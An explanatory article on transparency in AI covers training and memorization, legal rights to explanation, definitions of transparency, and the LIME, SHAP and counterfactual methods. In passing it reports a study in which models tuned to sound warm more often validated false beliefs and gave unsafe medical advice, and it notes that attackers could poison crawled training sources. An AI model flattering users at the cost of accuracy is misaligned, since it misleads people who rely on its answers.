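# Transparency in AI: What It Means, What Explanations Reveal, and Whether Training-Data Disclosure Can Be Assessed

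## What a model's outputs do not tell

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) is the availability of information about an AI system beyond its outputs. It covers why a system reached a decision, how its developer built it and what data the developer trained it on. Researchers and lawmakers also use the word more narrowly, for instance to mean only that a person can get an explanation of a decision. Demand for this information has grown as banks, employers and hospitals have adopted systems whose inner workings even their developers only partly understand.

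A bank may refuse a loan because of a model's score, and a chatbot may recommend a medicine that is dangerous for someone with the symptom the user described. The applicant and the chatbot user each see a short output, but most of what they would want to know next depends on how the model was made.

### How training makes a model

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The loan model's input is an application (income, debts, years at the current address), and its output is an estimated probability that the applicant will fail to repay. The parameters determine how much each part of the input changes that estimate.

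The developer collects records of past loans, including whether each borrower repaid, and uses a program to set the parameters from them. The parameters start at arbitrary values. The program then repeatedly computes the model's estimates for some past borrowers, measures the error against what happened, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, each step changes a parameter θ to θ − η × (∂L/∂θ), where L is the error, ∂L/∂θ is the rate at which the error changes as that parameter changes, and η is a small step size.

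A chatbot comes out of the same procedure at a vastly larger scale. At its core is a large language model, a neural network (layers of simple connected units, with a parameter for the strength of each connection) that predicts the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, sets out the stages. Developers first gather text, mostly from the internet, and filter it. In pre-training they run the model over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same parameters again on smaller and more carefully chosen material, such as model answers to typical questions, or answers that human raters have scored. (Companies often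 call this whole second stage post-training.)

Finally, the developer builds the model into a product with filters, a chat window and often web search. A chatbot's bad medical advice might therefore come more from a web page it has just fetched than from its training.

### Why the parameters are not a record of the data

Suppose the loan model had a single parameter, the overall rate of default. Training on 1,000 loans with 30 defaults would set it to 0.03. So would training on 10,000 loans with 300 defaults, or on 1,000 loans from another country with 30 defaults. The parameter depends on every record, but none of the records can be identified from it. Real models have many more parameters, but the difficulty remains because each training step combines the effects of many examples, and later steps change the same parameters again.

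In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a language model can store per parameter. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no pattern, so a model can only get better at predicting them by storing them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, less than the 4.7 bits needed to specify one randomly chosen letter of the alphabet. Their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. If the figure carries over to larger models, an 8-billion-parameter model they mention could store about 3.6 gigabytes, a very small part of the 15 trillion tokens it was trained on (nearly 1,900 per parameter). On ordinary text, their models stored particulars until their capacity ran out and then relied more on general patterns.

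Chatbots occasionally reproduce passages of their training text, but such output is weaker evidence of what a model was trained on than it seems. Morris and colleagues point out that a user can prompt a language model to produce almost any string, and that a model can correctly answer a sum that never appeared in its training data.

A model's parameters sometimes reveal the reasons for its output, if not the records it was trained on. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, give the example of a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A reasonably skilled person can see from the formula how the inputs produce the output. A bank with a loan model this simple could see why it refused someone, but it could not recover the data on past borrowers from the weights. Neural networks cannot be read even in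 this way. They spread information across many units at once, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

### The refused loan and the wrong medical answer

The output alone leaves the same four things open in both examples, though the possible answers differ.

| What the output leaves unknown | The refused loan | The wrong medical answer |
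|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered | Income, one old missed payment, the applicant's address, or a combination | The symptom, the wording of the question, an earlier message, or a web page the chatbot fetched |
| Which training examples shaped it | The past borrowers whose records set the weight on each factor | An outdated textbook, a forum post, or fine-tuning examples with a reassuring tone |
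| Where the data came from | The bank's own files, a credit agency, or a data broker | A web crawl, licensed journals, users' conversations, or text from another model |
| Who chose the data | The analysts who decided which years and which borrowers to include | The staff who filtered the text, and those who wrote instructions for the raters |

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that knowing what a dataset contains reveals little about why someone chose those contents. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own web crawlers, but outsiders do not know how those crawlers rank the pages they collect.

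A decision can come with very little information about how it was made. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, whom the court papers call CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in her case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed trade-secret protection for the rest. The Vienna court handling the dispute noticed that the information the agency had given CK pointed to a particularly high credit rating, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

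A medical chatbot's wrong answer may result from a training choice that has nothing to do with medicine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. Those models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, though their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of the more reliable models. A patient who gets a warm but wrong answer therefore cannot tell from the answer or from published test scores whether the error came from a gap in the medical text or from the training for warmth.

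The patient could ask the chatbot for its reasons, but the reply would come from the same process as the original answer. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) note in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* that nothing guarantees such a rationale is correct.

### Three questions, and who asks them

People who want more than the output may be asking any of three things:

1. Why did the system produce this output?
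2. What data did the developer train the model on?
3. Is the developer's account true?

They call for different evidence. The first requires examining or experimenting on the model, for instance by changing one item in the loan application and running it again. The second requires records that usually only the developer has. The third requires a check that does not rely on the developer's word.

Information that answers one question about an AI system can be useless for answering another. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes an example from litigation over Workday's hiring software. Workday's offer of training data appears to have covered the material from which one of its models learned to represent job skills. But to find out whether the software rejected some groups disproportionately often, the other side would need to know who applied,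 what scores they received and whether they advanced.

CK's case separates the first question from the third. The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included the personal data used, the formula, the value she received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. These would explain her score. The expert also included a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. Checking a statement about training data can be harder still. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) observes that if a company says it used no copyrighted material, outsiders would struggle to confirm this for every work.

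Who is asking also matters. The patient is a user, and Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) write in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* that non-technical users mostly want to know whether an answer is reliable enough to act on. The loan applicant never used the bank's model but is affected by it. She might use an explanation to correct a wrong entry, contest the refusal, or work out what to change before applying again. In Mei and colleagues' loan example, an applicant could accept a poor credit history as a reason, while a reason based on a legally protected characteristic would expose discrimination. In CK's case, the Court of Justice held that the explanation must let the person understand which of her data the company used and how. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over an algorithm does not achieve that, but telling her how far different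 data would have changed the result could help.

Rights holders, such as novelists, photographers and news publishers, care mainly about the second question. With an answer they could seek a licence fee, object, or sue, but few have one. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) reports that, of the artists surveyed for a UK government impact assessment, 22% said developers had used their work for AI training and 63% were unsure. Without better information, an author may be unable to support a claim before going to court.

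Regulators have reason to ask all three questions. A financial supervisor needs to know whether a bank can account for its refusals, and *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, treats the ability to explain a model's output as essential for regulatory compliance and consumer trust. Researchers want to know how training data affects a model's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to evidence that filtering training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats. To judge how well the filtering worked, researchers need to know what the developer removed.

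Much of the technical effort so far has gone into the first question. Explainable AI builds methods for telling people why a system produced an output or behaves as it does. Gyevnar and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the field had neglected the data.

### Why developers withhold training data

Developers were once more forthcoming. Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, name Google's T5 and Meta's first LLaMA as models from a period when companies shared more about their data. The trend since then has been towards saying less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores large developers out of 100, put the average at 40, down from 58 a year earlier, with training data among the most opaque areas. (The index also added new indicators and new companies that year, so part of the fall may come from the change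 of yardstick.)

One reason developers withhold details of their training data is competition. The choice and mixture of data can determine how good a model is, and rivals could copy a recipe that was expensive to find. Meta stated that it had "intentionally withheld" the data mixtures for its Llama 2 model for competitive reasons. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* recounts that authors suing Meta alleged the real purpose was to avoid scrutiny over copyright. Outsiders can rarely tell the two motives apart, because either one would lead a company to withhold the same information.

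Copyright is a strong motive for disclosing less about training data. Baack and colleagues report that both companies and public-interest projects commonly cite the threat of litigation as a reason for sharing less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic settled a claim over pirated books for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. The settlement received final approval on July 20, 2026. A US judge had earlier found that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, a legal exception that permits some copying without permission. The settled claim concerned how the company had obtained the books, which is the kind of fact an honest account of training data would reveal.

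Developers can also object to publishing training data on privacy grounds, because text from the web contains personal information. A December 2024 archive from Common Crawl, a free public collection of web pages that many developers use, held about 12,000 working passwords and access keys, according to *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025). Publishing a full training set could spread such material further. This is a good reason not to release raw text, especially private text such as users' conversations, but a much weaker reason not to name the sources or describe how the developer filtered them.

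Security is a reason to disclose less, since even a list of sources might help an attacker. Someone who knew which websites a developer collects text from could plant misleading text there before the next round of training. Mei and colleagues raise the same worry about disclosing how a system works, and they leave open how to balance disclosure against security.

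## Definitions of transparency in research, standards and law

Under several definitions in current use, a model can be transparent if its developer publishes its parameters but keeps its training data secret. Mei and colleagues list seven definitions, each from a different line of work. In reproducibility research, transparency means disclosing enough for others to match a system's performance. In fairness research, it means disclosing how a system represents and treats different groups. Mei and colleagues concluded that the word has too many meanings to express a precise policy aim. The definitions differ mainly over what information counts and whether anyone has to understand it.

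### Information about a system

The broadest definitions require only that information be available. *AI in Financial Services* (Ostmann and Dorobantu, 2021), written for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, defines transparency as "the availability of information about AI systems to relevant stakeholders". Ostmann and Dorobantu wanted firms to be able to show that their AI systems are trustworthy.

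They divide this information into system-logic information and process information. System-logic information concerns how a system turns inputs into outputs. PyKale's *Machine learning transparency*, a course page that follows their framework, breaks it down into which input variables the system uses, how these relate to the results, and what values would produce a particular result. A loan applicant who asks whether a 3% pay rise would change the decision is asking for system-logic information. Process information, the kind that training-data disclosure provides, covers everything else about how people designed, built and deployed the system, including how they managed the data, tested performance and trained the staff who use it.

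Someone may need both kinds of information to avoid a serious mistake. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. System-logic information would reveal that rule, but not that it arose because asthmatic patients in the data had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have taken away the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk.

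Availability also depends on the audience. A system may be transparent to a data scientist and opaque to a customer, so Ostmann and Dorobantu distinguish internal transparency, for a firm's own staff, from external transparency, for customers, regulators and the public. The distinction is useful when a firm has a good reason for secrecy. A bank that told customers how its fraud detection works would help fraudsters evade it, but as PyKale points out, that is no reason to keep the information from a regulator.

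In *AI Transparency in Practice*, a report for Mozilla, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) argue that explainability is only one part of transparency, which also covers a system's purpose, the metric it optimises, the origin of its data, its social and environmental effects, and who is responsible for it. They imagine pricing software that its maker advertises as finding the market price, but that actually maximises property owners' profits. An explanation of a flat's price based on its size and location could be accurate and still leave the tenant unaware of that aim. They also surveyed people who build AI systems. Of the 25 who answered a question about the metric their system optimised, only 68% thought it matched the system's stated goal. The sample was tiny, but the respondents had experience of making AI transparent and might be expected to have noticed and fixed a mismatch.

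Other broad definitions are closer to lists. Smith and colleagues sort the relevant information by stage into upstream inputs (training data, computing power, labour), the model itself, and downstream effects on users and society. The Foundation Model Transparency Index in effect defines transparency by its 100 indicators. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, include the type of algorithm, the datasets, the training procedure and the accuracy. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) defines transparency for language models more technically: the developer discloses the parameters, and users can observe the surrounding parts, such as filters and calls to other software. Dataset documentation is a further option.

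A weakness of the broad approach is that it sets no threshold for calling a system transparent. Every system is transparent to some degree, so someone still has to decide which information is relevant, to whom, and how much is enough.

### Understanding how a model works

Computer scientists have often used the word more narrowly. For Lipton, a model is transparent if a person can understand the mechanism by which it works. Lipton was responding to papers that called their models interpretable without saying what that meant, and proposed three levels at which a model might be transparent:

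- **Simulatability:** a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A branch in a decision tree might read "diastolic blood pressure over 150".
- **Algorithmic transparency:** the training procedure is well understood. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will converge on a unique solution, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

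On this account, no type of model is inherently transparent. A very deep decision tree or a linear model with a huge number of inputs may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a readable parameter can mislead, as in Lipton's example of a linear model where the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity.

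Researchers still use these levels, though their meanings have changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, as Lipton would recommend. But it defines algorithmic transparency as openness of the mathematical process from input to output. A neural network with published weights could arguably meet that definition, though it would not meet Lipton's.

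Lipton contrasts transparency with post hoc explanation, which may be useful without showing how the model works. A post hoc explanation might be a sentence of text, a map of the parts of an image that influenced the output, or a set of similar past cases. People often explain their decisions this way, even though nobody can follow the workings of their brains. Lipton concedes that the division is not absolute, since some post hoc methods are meant to show what particular parameters do.

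Gyevnar and colleagues make a related distinction between interpretability and explainability. By their definition, an interpretable model such as a linear regression becomes explainable only when a further method puts the relevant weights into a form that a layperson can use. They treat justification as a third, separate concept. For example, an engineer can justify a self-driving car's stop for a pedestrian as lawful and safe without knowing how the camera image led the car to stop.

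Explainability has no fixed meaning either. Sanderson and colleagues' strictest definition is a mathematical account of how a system processed an input to produce an output. Such an account is possible for a neural network with millions of parameters, but it is almost useless to a human reader. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, count model cards (short documents on a model's purpose and limits) as explainability tools, though a model card does not explain any particular output.

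Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) identifies three sources of opacity in algorithms. Companies and states keep algorithms secret on purpose, most people lack the skill to read code, and machine learning at scale does not proceed by steps that match human reasoning, so even an expert with full access may fail to follow what a model does. Disclosure or an outside audit can address secrecy, and education can address the lack of skill, while complexity calls for simpler models or better methods of explanation. Publishing a neural network's code therefore reduces secrecy but does not address the other two sources.

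### Disclosure that people can use

*Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions* (Saxon, Levy and colleagues, 2021) defines disclosive transparency as truth and clarity in what developers communicate about a system's function. It distinguishes this from explainability and from "invisibility", another sense of transparency in the research literature. It divides disclosive transparency into replicability, meaning that a description contains enough information to reproduce the system, and style-appropriateness, meaning that a member of the public could understand the description.

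They then tried to measure both, using short abstracts of papers that present language-processing systems. To measure replicability, they had a language model try to regenerate the full paper from its abstract. One of their scores is

R = Σ log p(t) over the paper's trigrams that the model recovered ÷ Σ log p(t) over all the paper's trigrams,

where a trigram t is a run of three words and p(t) is how common it is in a large body of papers. Rare phrases have a larger logarithm (in absolute size), so recovering them raises the score more. For style, they compared how probable each word of the abstract is under a model of general online English, V, and under a model of academic writing, A:

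C = Σ log [p(word under V) ÷ p(word under A)].

A higher C means that the abstract reads more like ordinary English.

Four doctoral students rated 55 abstracts on how well they explained each system's task, function and data. The style score correlated with the ratings for task (0.37), and the replicability score correlated with those for function (0.31) and data (0.28). All three correlations were statistically significant, but even the strongest accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ratings. The scores also don't measure truth, which is part of the definition, so an abstract that neatly summarised a false paper would score well.

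Some other researchers make truth a condition of transparency. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) argues that an explanation must be true of the underlying process, since otherwise it brings none of the expected benefits for fairness, safety or a person's ability to contest a decision. Mei and colleagues require honesty, meaning that information is true, as complete as necessary, and free of any intent to deceive. Under these definitions, calling a disclosure transparent assumes that someone has verified it, or at least that it would hold up if checked.

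Smith and Luka (2026), in *Transparency in Generative AI Systems*, a guide for managers, define transparency by usefulness. They compare it to the documentation of a building, where occupants need exit signs, operators need blueprints and inspectors need compliance reports. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) has a further condition, that the information should connect to people's lives and help them to act. Nobody can judge transparency in this sense from a developer's documents alone, because it depends on what readers manage to do with them. (Users themselves mostly associate transparency with accuracy and privacy.)

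Defining transparency by what is useful to one group can reduce what developers have to disclose to others. *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems* (2020) treats disclosing a dataset as less relevant than explaining the factors that inform a model and its effects on users. That is reasonable for someone who wonders why a shop recommended a coat, but it doesn't help a novelist who wants to know whether a company copied her books. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a review of earlier definitions of explainability, found that most concentrated on the model and also gave little attention to the training data.

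### Official wordings

Governments and standards bodies have mostly chosen broad definitions. *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, divides transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. Traceability means documenting the data, its collection and labelling, the algorithms and the system's decisions, so that someone can later find out why a decision was wrong. Explainability means being able to explain both the technical process and the human choices around the system. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do.

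Four later texts have similar aims. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, adopted a transparency principle in 2019 and revised it in 2024. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), an international standard for AI terms, is also voluntary. Recital 27 is in the preamble to the EU's AI Act (2024). Courts can use the recital to interpret the Act, but it creates no duties by itself.

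| Text | Training data | Reasons for an output | Notice that AI is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group | Document the datasets, and how people gathered and labelled them | Part of transparency | Part of transparency |
| OECD principle | Plain information on data sources, where feasible and useful | Plain information on factors and logic, where feasible and useful | Part of transparency |
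| NIST framework | Outside the definition, though the text recommends keeping records of data provenance | A separate property | Outside the definition |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Data sources and labelling, as examples of appropriate information | A separate property | Outside the definition |
| AI Act, Recital 27 | Only by implication, through "appropriate traceability" | Part of transparency | Part of transparency |

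The NIST framework distinguishes three properties. Transparency helps to show what happened in the system, explainability how the system made a decision, and interpretability why it made the decision and what that means for the user. In the EU texts, explainability is part of transparency. The difference could matter if a contract requires a "transparent" system without defining the word. A supplier that kept good records but could not explain individual decisions could claim to comply under NIST's definition, and the buyer could cite Recital 27 to argue that the supplier had not complied.

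Qualifying words in these definitions also give developers discretion over what to disclose. ISO/IEC 22989 defines a transparent system as one whose "appropriate information" is available to "relevant stakeholders", and the OECD's "where feasible and useful" leaves even more room. None of these texts specifies who decides what is appropriate or feasible, so a company could publish little and still claim to follow them. Recital 27 of the AI Act is vaguer about data than the expert group's guidelines, on which it draws. The Act's more concrete requirements on training data are in its articles, such as Article 53, which requires a public summary of the content used to train general-purpose models.

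### The right to an explanation

One narrow legal sense of transparency is a person's right to learn the reasons for a decision about her. US lenders that refuse credit must state the principal reasons and cannot just cite a low credit score. French law goes further for decisions by public bodies, letting a citizen ask which data an algorithm processed, where the data came from, and how the algorithm weighted the factors in her case.

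In the rest of the EU, lawyers argued for years over whether a right to explanation existed. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes certain significant decisions about them automatically. The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in Recital 71, which is not binding. Gyevnar and colleagues recount that some scholars derived the right from several articles read together, while others doubted that it existed or would be useful. It was also unclear whether a company had to describe its system in advance or explain a particular decision afterwards.

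The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely answered these questions in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the case over CK's phone contract. It held that the explanation had to enable her to understand and challenge the automated decision. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a lawyer's summary, notes that the company must explain the procedure and principles it applied but need not disclose the algorithm. If the company believes this explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the court or the data protection authority, which weighs her interest in access against the company's interest in secrecy and decides how much she may see.

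The court thus treats an explanation as a means of contesting a decision. Gyevnar and colleagues had described a "transparency gap" between this legal view, in which transparency serves other values such as accountability, and explainable AI, which tends to pursue transparency for its own sake. An accurate ranking of the factors in CK's score might satisfy a researcher but be of little use to CK if it did not help her find an error. They also cite the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who warn of the "illusion of a legal right": lawmakers might tolerate poor automated decisions as long as the people affected receive some explanation, even one they cannot use.

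The GDPR right has two limits. It is aimed at decisions made solely by automated means, so a company may avoid it by having an employee make the final choice. It also concerns the logic of the decision and the use of the person's own data, so someone like CK has no clear way to learn whose records a credit agency used to build its scoring formula.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly addresses the problem of human involvement. It applies when a deployer (the organisation using an AI system) bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers most uses in credit scoring and hiring. If the decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she has the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not apply where other EU law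 already provides this right.

It is uncertain when Article 86 takes full effect. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide that predates the 2026 amendment to the Act, gives the date as August 2, 2026. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, set a new date of December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems. These include systems used in employment, education and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says that the new date concerns Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and that anyone who assumes a blanket extension may overlook duties that still apply. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026.

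The literal reading is probably the better one, but there is a reasonable argument for the later date. Article 6, which classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III, so a deployer could reply that no system on the list legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the delay in broad terms that would fit this argument. Anyone who relies on Article 86 before December 2027 should expect the objection, and may also get a poor explanation. Article 13 requires the company that supplies a system to give the deployer the information needed to explain it, and that article is in the part of the Act that the amendment postponed.

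### Three systems compared

The practical differences between the definitions are clearest when one applies them to the same systems. Suppose a bank uses a decision tree with five yes-or-no questions and shows it to nobody outside the bank. A developer releases the weights of a large language model for anyone to download but does not disclose the training data. A research group publishes the weights, code and all the training data of another large language model, which is too complex for anyone to follow.

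| Definition of transparency | Secret decision tree | Open weights, undisclosed data | Fully open, too complex to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information is available (Ostmann and Dorobantu) | To the bank's staff only | Partly: the system's logic but not the process | Yes |
| A person can work through the model (simulatability, Lipton) | Yes, if allowed to see it | No | No |
| Someone can give a post hoc explanation (narrow sense) | Yes, though the tree already shows the reasons | Yes, but it may not be faithful | Yes, but it may not be faithful |
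| The description is enough to rebuild the system and is plainly written (Saxon and colleagues) | No | No | Enough to rebuild it, though perhaps not plainly written |
| Parameters and surrounding parts are open (*Tracing the Data Trail*) | No | Yes, if filters and tools are open too | Yes, if filters and tools are open too |
| People can use the information (Smith and Luka) | Not the applicant, unless the bank explains | Researchers, but few others | Researchers, but few others |
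| The person can understand and challenge a decision about her (GDPR, as read by the CJEU) | Yes, if the bank explains, and the tree can stay secret | Not from openness alone | Not from openness alone |

Whether the secret tree or the fully open model counts as transparent depends on the definition. A regulator who required transparency in Lipton's strictest sense would permit the tree and forbid the open model, while one who required public disclosure would do the opposite. Burrell's sources of opacity help explain why. The tree is opaque only because the bank keeps it secret, while the open model is opaque because it is complex and most people lack the skill to understand it.

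People could also reasonably disagree about how transparent the model with open weights is. Researchers can experiment on it to investigate why it produced a given output, but they have no account of the training data to compare with its behaviour. Whether one considers the model half transparent or not transparent at all depends on how much one cares about the data.

### Seeing a system and controlling it

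In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford object to the ideal of transparency itself, arguing that people too easily assume that someone who can see a system knows how it works and can govern it. They list ten limitations of transparency. For example, disclosure may have no effect on an organisation that is too powerful to be shamed, a company can hide a damaging fact among many harmless documents, and a disclosure may be out of date when it is read because the system has changed. They recommend looking across a system, at the people and institutions it connects, as well as inside it.

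The usual reply is that disclosure is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. Sanderson and colleagues call transparency necessary for accountability because without information nobody can identify who was responsible for which part of a system. In *Transparent to whom*, Kemper and Kolkman argue that holding an algorithm accountable also requires a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to question what they are told. *Trustworthy AI* (2021) adds that facts about how developers created a system often do not fully reveal how it works. All this is compatible with much of what Ananny and Crawford say. If an organisation discloses information and carries on as before, that is evidence that disclosure is not enough, but it does not show whether anyone could have held the organisation to account without disclosure.

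The claim that accountability requires disclosure to someone is much better supported than the claim that it requires publication. Smith and Luka recount that when Apple launched its credit card in 2019, customers noticed very different credit limits between spouses who shared their finances. They needed no inside information to see this, and regulators investigated, but the customers could not tell whether discrimination was the cause. New York's financial regulator examined records from the bank behind the card and eventually found no unlawful discrimination. The investigation required giving the regulator, but not the public, access to the lender's data.

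Ananny and Crawford's more damaging point is that disclosure can make matters worse, and calling disclosure necessary does not answer it. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky share this concern. They warn of "transparency washing", in which a company provides incomplete or misleading information merely to meet a demand, and of people who come to believe they have control that they lack. Whether this happens often is a factual question, but if it does, a badly designed disclosure duty could leave people less able to protect themselves than no duty at all.

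### What definitions can settle

Conceptual analysis can show without an experiment that one property does not guarantee another, because a single possible case is enough. The secret tree is simple but not open, so a law requiring simple models would not guarantee open ones. Nor would a law requiring openness guarantee understanding, since the fully open language model is not understood. Analysis can also show that two people who seem to disagree about a system agree on all the facts and are using different definitions.

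Definitions of transparency cannot show whether post hoc explanations are usually faithful, which takes mathematics and experiments on models. They also cannot show whether a developer's statement about its data is true, or whether people who receive the statement make better decisions. Nor do they settle conflicts between values, such as the one a judge faces when weighing CK's right of access against the credit agency's trade secrets.

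## What explanations can show in theory

A post hoc explanation is calculated, so some of its limits can be proved without testing it on a real model. The best-known methods run a model on altered inputs and record how the output changes. The results can be good evidence about which inputs mattered, but they are much weaker evidence about the training data, and no improvement to this kind of method could change that.

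### LIME: a simple formula for one neighbourhood

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates a complex model with a simple formula that only has to be accurate near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model, since it needs only the model's outputs. Take a model that scores patients' messages for urgency, and the message "chest pain since breakfast". LIME has four steps:

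1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise, here the words. (For an image, the parts are patches of similar pixels.)
2. Make many variants by deleting parts at random, and run the model on each one.
3. Give each variant a weight that falls with its distance from the original message.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the model's score from which words are present, so that errors on the closest variants count most.

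The formula g minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D² ÷ σ²),

where f(z) is the model's score for a variant z, D is the variant's distance from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weights fall. A cap on the number of words keeps the result short. The explanation might be that "chest" added 0.5 to the score and "pain" 0.3.

The result depends on how large a neighbourhood the analyst chooses. For example, a bank might approve everyone who earns at least £45,000 and refuse everyone else. Around an applicant who earns £30,000, a narrow neighbourhood contains no approvals, so income gets a coefficient of zero. A wide neighbourhood contains some approvals, so income gets a positive coefficient. Both results are accurate over their own range, but only the second is useful to the applicant.

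Ribeiro and colleagues point out two other weaknesses. First, the chosen parts may be unable to express the reason. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", for example, no list of patches will explain the label. Second, if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear formula. LIME can at least measure how badly its formula fits the variants, and an analyst can report that error with the explanation.

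### SHAP: dividing the score

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the input features as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

Suppose a model has two features, A and B. Its score is 0 with neither, 10 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 50 with both. A's contribution depends on whether it is added before or after B. A adds 10 points if it comes first (from 0 to 10) and 30 if it comes second (from 20 to 50). A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders, so A's value is 20. B adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its value is 30. The two values add up to the full score of 50.

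With more features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. M is the total number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 20 features, there are more than a million sets to evaluate, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample.

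Lundberg and Lee prove that only this way of dividing a score has all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature never loses credit when the model changes in a way that makes that feature matter more. That is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to other ways of dividing a score, but a divided score may not answer the question someone has. Another model could score 0 with neither feature, 20 with A alone, 30 with B alone and 50 with both. Its Shapley values would also be 20 and 30, but removing A from the full input would lower the score by 30 points in the first model and only 20 in the second.

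SHAP also needs a way to handle missing features, because most models cannot run with someone's income left blank. It defines v(S) as the model's average output over the values that the missing features might take, and software usually draws these values from a background dataset of other cases. A common shortcut is to draw each missing feature without regard to the known ones. This can produce impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old who has spent 30 years at the same address, and the explanation then depends partly on how the model treats them.

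### Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different output. The standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, is an applicant who is told that the bank refused her because she earns £30,000, and that it would have lent to her at £45,000. She needs no knowledge of the model to understand this. To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

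λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output and d is the distance from the real input x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

Which change counts as "smallest" depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the bank requires income minus 1.5 times debts to reach £30,000, and the applicant earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, which gives her a total of £15,000. She would qualify if she either earned £45,000 or cleared her debts. In pounds, clearing the debts is the smaller change. But Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies between people (its median absolute deviation). If this is £12,000 for income and £4,000 for debts, the rise in income counts as 1.25 units and the debt repayment as 2.5. The bank would then tell her about her income and might never mention the debts, which she may have a better chance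 of changing. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals for this reason.

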